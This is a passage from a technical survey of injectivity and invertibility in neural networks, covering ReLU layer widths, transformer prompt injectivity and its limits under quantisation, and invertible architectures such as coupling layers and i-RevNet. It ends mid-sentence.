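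Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, uses this idea to calculate upper bounds on the width a network needs, as a multiple of n:

| Layer | Width divided by n | Width divided by the previous layer's width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7004 | 6.7004 |
| 2 | 8.267 | 1.2338 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 1.1479 |
| 4 | 10.124 | 1.0668 |

The first row is the single-layer estimate, so the other rows rely on its assumptions. Paleka and Clum proved that, for any depth L, a last layer of n(C₁ + C₂ L log L) units is wide enough, where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

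The width need not grow with depth if the network can shrink its data between layers. Puthawala and colleagues alternate injective ReLU layers with random linear layers that reduce each data point to 2n + 1 numbers, and prove that the resulting network is injective with probability 1. With n = 1, the data form a curve, and randomly projecting a curve from a higher-dimensional space into three dimensions almost never makes it cross itself.

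### Other activations, pooling and normalisation

Some activation functions, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, never give two different numbers the same output. A layer with such a function is injective whenever W is, so n Gaussian units are enough. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, and if that constant is very small, the inverse is sensitive to noise.

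A layer can be injective even if its activation function repeats values. Analytic functions are those that equal a convergent power series near every point, so they can't be flat on an interval unless they are constant everywhere. A theorem in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) implies that for any analytic activation that isn't a polynomial, such as sine or swish, 2n + 1 units with random weights and biases are injective on all inputs with n coordinates. Intuitively, pairs of inputs form a family with 2n dimensions, and each random unit removes one dimension from the set of pairs that the layer still maps to the same output.

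Sum pooling applies the same layer to every item in a collection and adds up the results. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the items, and with ReLU it can lose more information. The collections {1, 3} and {2, 2} both give 4, since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Every ReLU network of finite size is linear on some region, so different collections in that region can have the same sum. The same is true of leaky ReLU networks. With an analytic activation that isn't a polynomial, 2kd + 1 random units are enough to give different collections different sums, for collections of up to k points with d coordinates each. But recovering a collection from its sum is never stable in the worst case.

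Amir and colleagues compared activation functions on 600 graphs, using networks that update each node by summing over its neighbours. They tested whether the networks could tell apart all the graphs that a standard procedure, the Weisfeiler–Leman test, can. With one number per node, the networks with tanh, swish and sine never failed, while the ReLU network failed 17 times. With 100 numbers per node, the ReLU network never failed either.

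Max pooling is continuous and outputs fewer numbers than it receives, so it can't be injective on the whole space. The original input can still be recoverable if the layer before the pooling adds enough redundancy. For example, max(u, 0) = ReLU(u), so max pooling over the pairs (x, 0) and (−x, 0) gives ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their difference is x.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same list. Batch normalisation usually loses no information after training, because it then applies the same fixed shift and scale to every input.

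### Checking a given layer

The spanning condition is quick to check for one x but much harder to check for every x. The rows divide the input space into regions where the sign of each row's inner product with x is constant, and the number of regions can grow like mⁿ.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete. If a layer isn't injective, the list of rows that fail to span at some x is a short proof of this. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide injectivity in polynomial time, even if all biases are zero and each row has at most two nonzero weights.

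The proof turns a directed graph into a layer. One node has the fixed value 0, the other nodes are the inputs, and each arrow becomes a unit that outputs the difference between the values at its two ends if that difference is positive. An input x puts the nodes in order of value, and the active units are those whose arrows point the right way in this order. The weight rows of these units span the input space exactly when their arrows connect all the nodes. An algorithm that decides injectivity could therefore also decide whether deleting a set of arrows that contains no cycle can disconnect the graph, which is known to be NP-hard.

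They also found an algorithm for layers with few inputs. It looks for an x whose active rows don't span the space, and builds up the list of active rows one at a time. If the layer has n inputs, Helly's theorem implies that the algorithm needs to consider at most n + 1 candidates for each new row. Each choice adds an independent row, so after n choices the rows span the space and that branch of the search ends. The search has at most about (n + 1)ⁿ branches, however many units the layer has. This is about 26 billion for 10 inputs, and a number with more than 2,000 digits for 784 inputs.

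For deeper networks, even this kind of algorithm probably doesn't exist. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that with three or more layers, counting the output layer, the problem is coW[ℓ − 2]-hard in the number of inputs, where ℓ is the number of layers. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can then match the single-layer case, where the running time is a polynomial in the number of units times a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

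General-purpose solvers can check whether a small network is injective on a limited region. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to find, among pairs of inputs in the region that have the same output, the pair that is furthest apart. If that distance is 0, the network is injective there, and otherwise the solver returns a colliding pair. For a random network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of ten units, the paper certifies injectivity within 0.322 of the input −1.

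All these hardness results concern the worst case. Someone who builds a layer from opposite pairs knows that it is injective without checking.

### Collisions that are hard to find

Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. Collisions are easy to find in a Gaussian ReLU layer with real-valued inputs and well under 4n units. Linear programming finds an x at which almost none of the first 2n units are active, as in the lower bound above, which leaves fewer than n units active in total. Solving linear equations then gives a direction v orthogonal to the active rows, and x collides with x + tv for small t. Between 4n and about 6.7n units, collisions still exist, but this method no longer finds them.

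In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study whether finding collisions can be infeasible even when many must exist. In their layers, unlike those above, each of the n inputs and m outputs is 1 or −1. Because m < n, there are more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist. The weights are Gaussian, and the person looking for a collision knows them.

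The difficulty of the search depends on the activation function. If the function outputs the sign of each product, a collision finder can pick an x, compute its output and search for a second input with the same output. Known message-passing algorithms are expected to succeed when m/n is below 1.1, although nobody has proved it.

The researchers also give a provable method for finding two inputs with the same output when the activation is constant above some value κ. The method first gives the inputs opposite signs on a block of coordinates, so that they differ substantially. It then gives both the same sign on each remaining coordinate, chosen to push every product above κ, which makes their outputs identical. The method works when m/n is small enough and κ is at most a constant times 1/√(m/n).

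The hardness result is for an activation that switches between 1 and −1 many times. Each unit has an odd number K of public thresholds, drawn at random between −κ and κ, and its output changes sign whenever the product crosses one of them. An online algorithm settles the coordinates in sequence and never revises them. For any fixed m/n below 1, if κ and K are large enough, every online algorithm has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a fixed fraction of their coordinates. The proof shows that colliding inputs can be close together or far apart, but not at intermediate distances, and a step-by-step search can't cross that gap.

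The theorem does not cover algorithms that revise earlier choices, including message-passing, algebraic and quantum methods. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when m/n is close enough to 1. They leave open the case of an activation that outputs 1 when the product is between −κ and κ and −1 otherwise. For example, no known algorithm or hardness argument applies at κ ≈ 0.675 and m/n ≈ 0.9.

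## Encodings that are lossless on the data, including language model prompts

An encoder that maps some different inputs to the same output can still be lossless on the data. If the data fill a small enough part of the space around them, almost every smooth encoder with enough outputs is lossless on them. Language model prompts are an extreme case, because only finitely many exist up to any given length.

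### Embedding theorems

Suppose a dataset consists of all the images of one digit as it rotates through a full circle. These images form a closed curve in 784-dimensional pixel space. An encoder with one continuous output must give some different images the same code, because any continuous real-valued function on a circle takes some value twice. With two outputs, the encoded curve may cross itself like a figure eight, and small changes to the encoder move the crossing without removing it. With three outputs, a tiny change is enough to remove the crossing.

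The same reasoning works for larger sets. If the inputs vary in k independent ways, pairs of inputs vary in 2k dimensions, and requiring a pair to match on one output typically removes one of those dimensions. A typical encoder with more than 2k outputs therefore has no collisions, as with random analytic units. Hassler Whitney proved a version of this for smooth sets in 1936.

Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke extended the result to sets that aren't smooth, such as fractals, using the box-counting dimension. If covering a set takes N(ε) boxes with sides of length ε, this dimension is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. It is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a smooth surface, and it can be a fraction. If n is greater than twice the dimension of a compact set, almost every smooth map into n numbers is injective on that set. Here "almost every" means, roughly, that adding a random map from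 a suitable family to any smooth map makes it injective on the set with probability 1.

Their application was reconstructing the state of a physical system from a series of measurements. A delay-coordinate map encodes the state as the values of one measured quantity at n successive moments, and the theorem also holds for almost every map of this kind. Schroer, Sauer and colleagues (1998) point out that the reconstructed set often intersects itself when n is at most twice the dimension. These intersections may do little harm. In the figure eight, only the crossing point is ambiguous, and a decoder can still recover every other point. *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) applies this weaker approach to almost every orbit of a system instead of all of them.

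If digits varied in 20 independent ways, 41 outputs would be enough for the theorem, and ArchNet's MNIST encoder has 15,680. But this doesn't prove that the encoder is lossless on digits, because the theorem covers almost all smooth maps, and ReLU networks of a given shape are a negligible share of all maps. If every unit in a ReLU layer is well below zero before the ReLU on part of the data, the layer gives all those inputs the same output, and still does after any small change to its weights. Proving that a type of network is usually lossless requires an argument about its weights.

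### The theorem about prompts

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process. Most language models are transformers, which first replace each token of the prompt with a learned vector called its embedding. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block contains attention heads and a small neural network. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and the ones before it. The network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position. The last-token hidden state is the vector at the last position after the last block, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from it.

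*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely have different last-token states. This holds even though a prompt of any length becomes a vector of fixed length, attention averages many vectors into one, and layer normalisation maps different vectors to the same output.

Let θ be the model's weights, K the maximum prompt length, and r(s; θ) the last-token state for a prompt s. If the starting weights are drawn from any distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and the model is trained for any fixed number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability 1, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′ of up to K tokens.

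The theorem requires an analytic activation function, at least four numbers per state and at least one attention head in each block. Layer normalisation must also add a small positive constant to the variance to prevent division by zero. The activation condition is realistic, since all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic activations.

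### How the proof works

The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the weights as the variable. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

and the prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A transformer with an analytic activation combines sums, products, exponentials and divisions by numbers that are never 0, so h is an analytic function of the weights.

An analytic function is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, w₁ − w₂ is 0 only on a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area. ReLU(w) doesn't follow this rule, since it is 0 for every negative w but not for positive ones, so the theorem leaves out ReLU networks.

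We still have to show that h isn't 0 everywhere, and for this we need only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can set all the weights in the blocks to 0, so that each vector passes through unchanged, and give the two last tokens, or the two last positions, different embeddings.

If the prompts s and s′ have the same length and the same last token, they must differ earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues take the first position where the prompts differ and build one attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to it. They give the token that s has there and the last token the same embedding e, and set all other token embeddings to 0. The head copies the e component of what it attends to, so the last position receives e for s and almost nothing for s′, and the last-token states differ.

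The published construction misses one case. If s is "a b" and s′ is "b b", the first token of s′ is the same as the last token, so it also has the special embedding. The head then retrieves e from both prompts, and the states are equal. Swapping s and s′ fixes this, because "a" then has a zero embedding and "b" does not.

For each pair of prompts, the weights that cause a collision form a set of measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so weights drawn from a distribution with a density avoid all collisions with probability 1.

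Training could still cause collisions by compressing a region of possible weights into a set with no volume. If the loss for a single weight were θ²/2 and the step size were 1, one step would send every starting value to 0. The proof rules this out using the determinant of I − η∇²L, the matrix of derivatives of a gradient step, where η is the step size and L the loss. This determinant is an analytic function of the weights. When all weights are 0, it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the number of entries in a state and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. Because η and ‖w‖ are both below 1, it is positive there, so it can be 0 only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step may stretch or bend a small region but can't reduce its volume to 0. The weights therefore still have a density after every step, and the probability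 of a collision stays 0.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer of the network and to other smooth optimisers, such as Adam. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a step, and low-precision updates fall outside this proof, although large models usually train with both.

### Prompts that collide anyway

Two tokens with exactly equal embeddings cause collisions, because swapping one for the other never changes the state. This would happen if software filled the embeddings of several unused vocabulary entries with zeros, though Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as something an adversary would have to engineer.

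The proof also assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2. Llama and Mistral models instead use rotary position encoding, which changes the attention weights but not the vectors that attention averages. In a prompt that repeats a single token, those vectors are identical, so the attention weights don't affect their average. The last-token state is then the same for one copy of the token as for a hundred, apart from rounding errors, whatever the model's weights are. Llama's tokenizer avoids the problem by putting a start-of-text token before each prompt, because that token's share of the average depends on the prompt's length. Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for such cases by showing that, for each layer, either some prompts collide whatever the weights are, or collisions occur only for a set of weights of measure zero.

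The assumption that weights and states are real numbers matters more. A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, and any finite set has measure zero. All the models anyone has run therefore belong to a set on which the theorem allows exceptions. The theorem is a good reason to expect few collisions in practice, but it can't guarantee that a particular model has none.

It also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between states. Two states that differ only in the hundredth decimal place count as distinct, even though a computer would normally round the difference away.

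### Searching for collisions

To see how large the distances are in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a collection of Python code. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion for each model and layer, and found no collisions. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶. The smallest distances they found in four of the models were:

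| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the last-layer minimum for Llama is 1.274 rather than 0.620, and Nikolaou and colleagues don't explain the difference. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were Python snippets that differed only in the line breaks at the end.

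Most pairs of texts from the internet have little in common, so comparing them is an easy test. In a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and again found no collisions. They count more than 343 billion pairs per model. This fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, so they compared only continuations of the same prompt. For GPT-2 Small, the other model in this test, the same calculation gives about 12.6 billion pairs.

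Another test used 10,000 passages of 50 tokens, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word is "dog" every time, so the models could predict it without information from the passage. But the last-layer states of any two prompts were at least 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 apart in Llama. In the first layer, the minimum distances were only 0.012 and 0.046.

### Why long prompts must collide

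With finite precision, some long prompts must share a last-token state, because there are more prompts than states. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token can carry log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, roughly the longest the model accepts, can carry about 2.2 million bits. The last-token state has 4,096 numbers, which hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. There are thus about 2^2,172,000 prompts of that length and at most 2^65,536 states.

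At 16.97 bits per token, 65,536 bits can encode about 3,862.2 tokens, so collisions must exist among prompts of 3,863 tokens, about 3% of the maximum length. At 32 bits per number, collisions must exist from 7,725 tokens. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per state, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. At 16 bits per number, collisions must exist from 787 tokens, but at 32 bits there are enough possible states for every prompt to have a different one.

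This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real numbers have unlimited digits. But even with unlimited digits, the states would be crowded. If no state of Llama-3.1-8B is longer than R, at least two prompts of 128,000 tokens must have states less than 10⁻¹⁵⁹ · R apart. Balls centered on the states don't overlap if their radius is half the smallest distance between two states, and they all fit into a ball with a radius only slightly larger than R. Since volume grows with the 4,096th power of the radius, 2^2,172,000 balls fit only if they are extremely small.

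The count includes every string of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If ordinary text carries about 4 bits per token, plausible texts outnumber states only at lengths of about 16,000 tokens or more, and people have written a tiny fraction of those texts. If people have sent 10¹⁵ prompts so far, and their states were random draws from the 2^65,536 possibilities, the probability of any collision would be about 2^(−65,437). Real states aren't random draws, since similar prompts have similar states, so the true probability could be much higher. The count proves that colliding prompts exist, but it doesn't show what they look like or whether anyone would write them.

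It also doesn't prove that shorter prompts are safe, because a model may use only some of the available states. Floating-point layers can be injective when they have enough outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) constructs floating-point layers that are injective on all floating-point inputs, with six times as many outputs as inputs.

### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

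Von Strauss tested how coarse the rounding must be before real texts collide, meaning that two stored states are identical in every bit. The experiments ran 100,000 texts, mainly film reviews and web pages, through Llama-3 models of one to eight billion weights and smaller Qwen models. There were no collisions when the models ran in their usual 16-bit format or when each number in the states was rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

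A state of 4,096 numbers has 2^16,384 possible values at 4 bits, so 100,000 texts could easily each have their own. They collided because of the rounding method. Von Strauss rounded each number to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between −R and R, where R is the largest absolute value anywhere in the layer. One very large number therefore makes the steps wide for all the others, and many ordinary differences between texts disappear.

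Rounding cannot cause collisions if it moves every state by less than m/2, where m is the margin, the smallest distance between any two states in the set. This limit is exact, because moving the two closest states by m/2 each, to their midpoint, makes them equal. Rounding with step δ moves each of a state's d numbers by at most δ/2, and so moves the state by at most √d · δ/2. Rounding is therefore safe if δ < m/√d. For 4,096 numbers, R must be below about 2m at 8 bits and about m/8 at 4 bits. According to von Strauss, the measured values are consistent with the 8-bit condition at every layer, but the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. A layer that fails the condition may still have no collisions, since the condition assumes the worst possible rounding.

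Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit and 8-bit rounding and found no collisions at all, but they rounded the weights. These were the smallest last-layer distances:

| Model | Original weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The two results are compatible. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its states at finer precision, and there is no reason to expect that model to give different prompts the same state. Rounding the states is a many-to-one function, so it can make the states of different prompts identical. Someone who runs a model with 4-bit weights still has states that identify their prompts, but someone who stores the states at 4 bits may not.

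Nikolaou and colleagues write that rounding the weights more than doubles the minimum distance. The table supports this at 8 bits, but at 4 bits only for Phi-4-mini. Larger distances don't necessarily mean better separation, because rounding may have made all the states longer.

### Separation in longer prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small the smallest distance between states rises quickly with prompt length and then levels off, and they conclude that collisions are unlikely at any length. Von Strauss's results for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens are less reassuring. The distances between nearest neighbours stayed fairly stable after correcting for the length of the state vectors, but the estimated co-Lipschitz constant shrank as prompts grew. Von Strauss estimated this constant by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions where their prompts differ,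 then taking the lowest 1% of this ratio over 50,000 random pairs.

The choice of pairs explains much of the decline. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens multiplies the divisor by about 32. If the distance stays the same, the ratio falls by the same factor. The measurement therefore doesn't show that a single-word change is harder to detect in a long prompt than in a short one.

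*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026), however, gives a theoretical reason to expect that. It proves that if two inputs share a long text and the same last token, the distance between their last-token states is at most a constant divided by the length of the shared text. Attention is a weighted average, and if the scores behind the weights are bounded, a few differing tokens among thousands can receive only a small share of the weight. So no single margin can hold for prompts of every length. The constant may be very large, because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, and a trained model can concentrate its attention on one token in a long text. Testing this would require long prompts that differ in a single early word, which neither set of experiments compared systematically.

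### Extensions and replies in 2026

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the theorem's proof extends it from hidden states to output distributions, so that different prompts almost surely also give different next-token probabilities. The extension still assumes real numbers.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) extends the result to the states at all token positions and applies it to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states. Prompts produce only isolated points in the space of possible states, and the paper proves that a steered state is almost surely not one of them. In that case, a decoder that maps states back to prompts has no correct answer.

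Other work uses the theorem to argue about privacy. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats any system that stores or transmits hidden states as handling a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the states at all positions, though the paper describes it as working from the last-token state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) takes the theorem as proof that recovery has a single correct answer and says the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

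*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) argues that injectivity on a finite set is almost guaranteed and therefore not very informative. Badger froze several pretrained models and trained a decoder for each to reconstruct the whole input from the last-token state. The models were BERT large (an older text encoder) and small Llama and Qwen language models. The decoders got 35% to 40% of tokens right on 16-token inputs and 5% to 6% on 512-token inputs.

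Most of that remaining accuracy may not depend on what the models learned. In a separate experiment with smaller transformers, a decoder got 5.01% of the tokens right when the encoder had learned to predict text and 4.67% when it had random weights. The theorem covers both random and trained weights, so it doesn't show whether an encoder makes its input easy to recover. Badger's decoders also had limited training, so a larger effort might recover more. But when Badger trained the same kind of transformer together with its decoder to reproduce the input, the decoder got 95.4% of the tokens right at a length of 256.

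## Networks built to be invertible, and what rounding does to them

An ordinary network may happen to be lossless, but recovering its inputs still requires training a decoder or searching for each input. Some networks avoid this because every layer has an inverse that one can write down or compute, whatever the weights are. In exact arithmetic these networks never lose information, but rounding on a computer can make some of them impossible to invert.

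### Coupling layers

A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and changes b in a way that depends on a. An additive coupling layer computes

(a, b) → (a, b + t(a)),

where t is usually a small neural network. To invert the layer, we read a from the output, compute t(a) again and subtract it. The inverse never has to undo t itself, so t can contain ReLUs, pooling or anything else that loses information.

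An affine coupling layer also multiplies b by scales that depend on a:

(a, b) → (a, b · s(a) + t(a)).

The inverse subtracts t(a) and divides by s(a). This works as long as no scale is 0, so designers compute the scales with a function that is always positive, such as the exponential or the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

One layer leaves a unchanged, so the next layer usually swaps the roles of a and b. Two additive layers are enough to make the XOR labels easy to read. The first replaces x2 with u = x2 − x1, and the second replaces x1 with v = x1 + 2|u|. A network can compute |u| as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

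| Input (x1, x2) | Label | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single threshold now gives the label, which is 1 exactly when v is above 1.5. The inputs can still be recovered, since x1 = v − 2|u| and x2 = u + x1.

According to *m-RevNet* (2021), a network called NICE introduced additive coupling, its successor RealNVP improved it, and RevNet adapted it. RevNet uses it to save memory. Training normally stores every layer's output until the gradient computation needs it, but a reversible network can recompute these outputs backwards from the last layer. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that Feistel ciphers, a classic family of encryption methods, have a similar structure. In a cipher, the function t depends on the secret key.

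### Invertible residual blocks

A residual block adds a correction to its input, F(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network called the residual branch. Without a restriction on g, the block can lose information. For example, if g(x) = −x, every output is 0.

A residual block, which maps x to x + g(x), is injective if g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. If x and x′ had the same output, x − x′ would equal g(x′) − g(x), whose length is at most L times the distance between x and x′. Since L is below 1, that distance must be 0.

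There is generally no formula for the inverse, but a simple iteration finds it. Given an output y, we want the x that satisfies x = y − g(x). We start from x₀ = y and repeatedly compute xₖ₊₁ = y − g(xₖ). Then

‖xₖ₊₁ − x‖ = ‖g(xₖ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L ‖xₖ − x‖,

so each step multiplies the error by L or less. Banach's fixed-point theorem also guarantees that a solution exists for every y, which makes the block bijective. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes at most 20 steps if L is 0.5 and 62 steps if L is 0.8. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps are enough in most cases, though its own experiments usually ran 50 to 100.

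Designers keep L below 1 by limiting how much each weight matrix in g can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so L is at most the product of the matrices' maximum stretching factors.

The limit has to hold for every input of interest. For example, x + 0.1x² is nearly x when x is close to 0, but it sends both 0 and −10 to 0. Cui and colleagues describe the same effect in simulations that advance in small time steps. A step can have two starting points, but the second moves further away as the step gets shorter.

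### What these networks can't do

A network made of coupling layers or invertible residual blocks has as many outputs as inputs. If its component functions are continuous, so are the network and its inverse, which makes the network a homeomorphism. It can stretch and bend space, but it can't tear space or merge distinct points.

This limits what a linear classifier can do with the outputs. Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 and the other fills a ring around it, with radii between 2 and 3. No homeomorphism of the plane makes the two classes separable by a straight line. If the ring's image lies on one side of a line, so does everything it encloses, including the disc's image. The same argument applies to a sphere inside a larger sphere in any number of dimensions.

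We can solve the problem by appending a 0 to every point and using an additive coupling layer to add x1² + x2² to this third coordinate. The third coordinate is then at most 1 on the disc and at least 4 on the ring, so a horizontal plane separates them. The XOR encoder from the first section is also an additive coupling layer, which adds x1x2 to the third coordinate of (x1, x2, 0).

*Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses an encoder of this type to estimate the state of a physical system. The encoding has more coordinates than the state. Coupling layers compute as many coordinates as the state has, and an ordinary network computes the rest. Inverting the coupling layers recovers the state exactly for every choice of weights. The output map also includes an error term that measures how inconsistent the extra coordinates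 are with the others. This term is 0 for a true encoding, so it affects the output only at points that the encoder could never produce.

### Classifying without discarding information

These restrictions might have made invertible networks bad classifiers. Many researchers believed that a classifier works by gradually discarding information irrelevant to the label, partly because it is hard to recover images from the hidden layers of ordinary networks. Jacobsen and colleagues built i-RevNet to test whether classifiers need to discard this information.

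RevNet used additive coupling, but it also contained max pooling and other steps that lose information. i-RevNet replaces these with a rearrangement that turns each 2 × 2 square of numbers into four channels at one position, which makes the picture smaller but keeps every number. *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network* (2025) describes this squeezing as the conventional way for invertible networks to gain channels. i-RevNet loses information only at the end, when it averages over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes one score per class.

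The researchers trained both versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring category is wrong.

| Network | Lossless before the final step | Top-1 error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
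| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

So a network can classify photographs well without discarding anything before the last step. But the injective version needed about seven times as many weights as the ResNet to match its accuracy, and the bijective version, with about as many weights as the RevNet, was 1.5 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues hadn't tried many settings and expected that more engineering would narrow the gap. Training also took a third longer than for a plain RevNet.

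Linear classifiers trained on the output of each block of the bijective network, using 100 of the categories, became more accurate with depth, much as they did in the ResNet. When the averaged outputs of the last layer were projected onto the directions in which they vary most, accuracy dropped noticeably only if 200 directions or fewer were kept. The network keeps all the details of the image but moves what matters for the label into a small part of its output.

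*Training Invertible Neural Networks as Autoencoders* (Nguyen, Ardizzone and Köthe, 2023) compares invertible networks with ordinary autoencoders, which reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. The results were similar when the middle layer was very narrow, and the invertible networks did better when it was wider. The paper suggests that invertible networks may not themselves lose information, so adding layers wouldn't limit the quality of the reconstruction.

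### Class scores that miss important changes

If only the last step loses information, we can look at exactly what it loses. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) removed the final projection and used 1,000 of the network's outputs directly as class scores, ignoring the rest. The network's top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of the standard networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

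The researchers then combined the class scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. This produced a picture that looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They could do this with almost any image and any set of scores, and the same happened with MNIST digits. The problem is not limited to invertible networks, since a gradient search found similar images, with approximately matching scores, for a ResNet152, which has no inverse.

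In terms of mutual information, with z_s for the class scores and z_n for the other outputs,

I(x; y) = I(z_s; y) + I(z_n; y | z_s).

The full output has as much information about the label as the image does, because the network is invertible. Ordinary training increases the label information in the class scores, but it doesn't force the scores to reflect every feature that people would use. For instance, if the background is enough to tell cats from dogs, the scores need not depend on the animal. In one experiment, a classifier trained on the outputs other than the class scores did even better than the class scores.

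The constructed images don't contradict the network's test accuracy, because a normal test set contains no such images. The researchers also trained a network on points from two spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10, and it reached 100% accuracy. It classified points by comparing two of its outputs, which amounts to a flat boundary, so by the enclosure argument above it must be wrong somewhere on the spheres. The wrong points were evidently too rare to show up in the test, but the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

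Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused outputs, while training the main network to make this as hard as possible. This pushes the label information into the class scores. To test it, they added to each MNIST training digit a pixel whose position revealed the label, and left the pixel out of the test images. In a second version, the background texture revealed the label during training and was random in the test images.

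| Error on the changed test images | Pixel removed | Texture randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new training | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but that is relative to the ResNet. The new training lowered the invertible network's own error by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test, but the network still got most of the texture images wrong.

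### How an inverse amplifies rounding errors

So far we have assumed exact arithmetic. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied what happens on real computers. Their main tool is the bi-Lipschitz map, an invertible function F for which both F and its inverse have a finite Lipschitz constant. If these constants are L and L*, then for any two inputs

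(1/L*) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The left side prevents F from moving different inputs too close together.

Suppose the exact encoding is z = F(x), but the computer stores z + δ because of rounding. Applying the exact inverse gives

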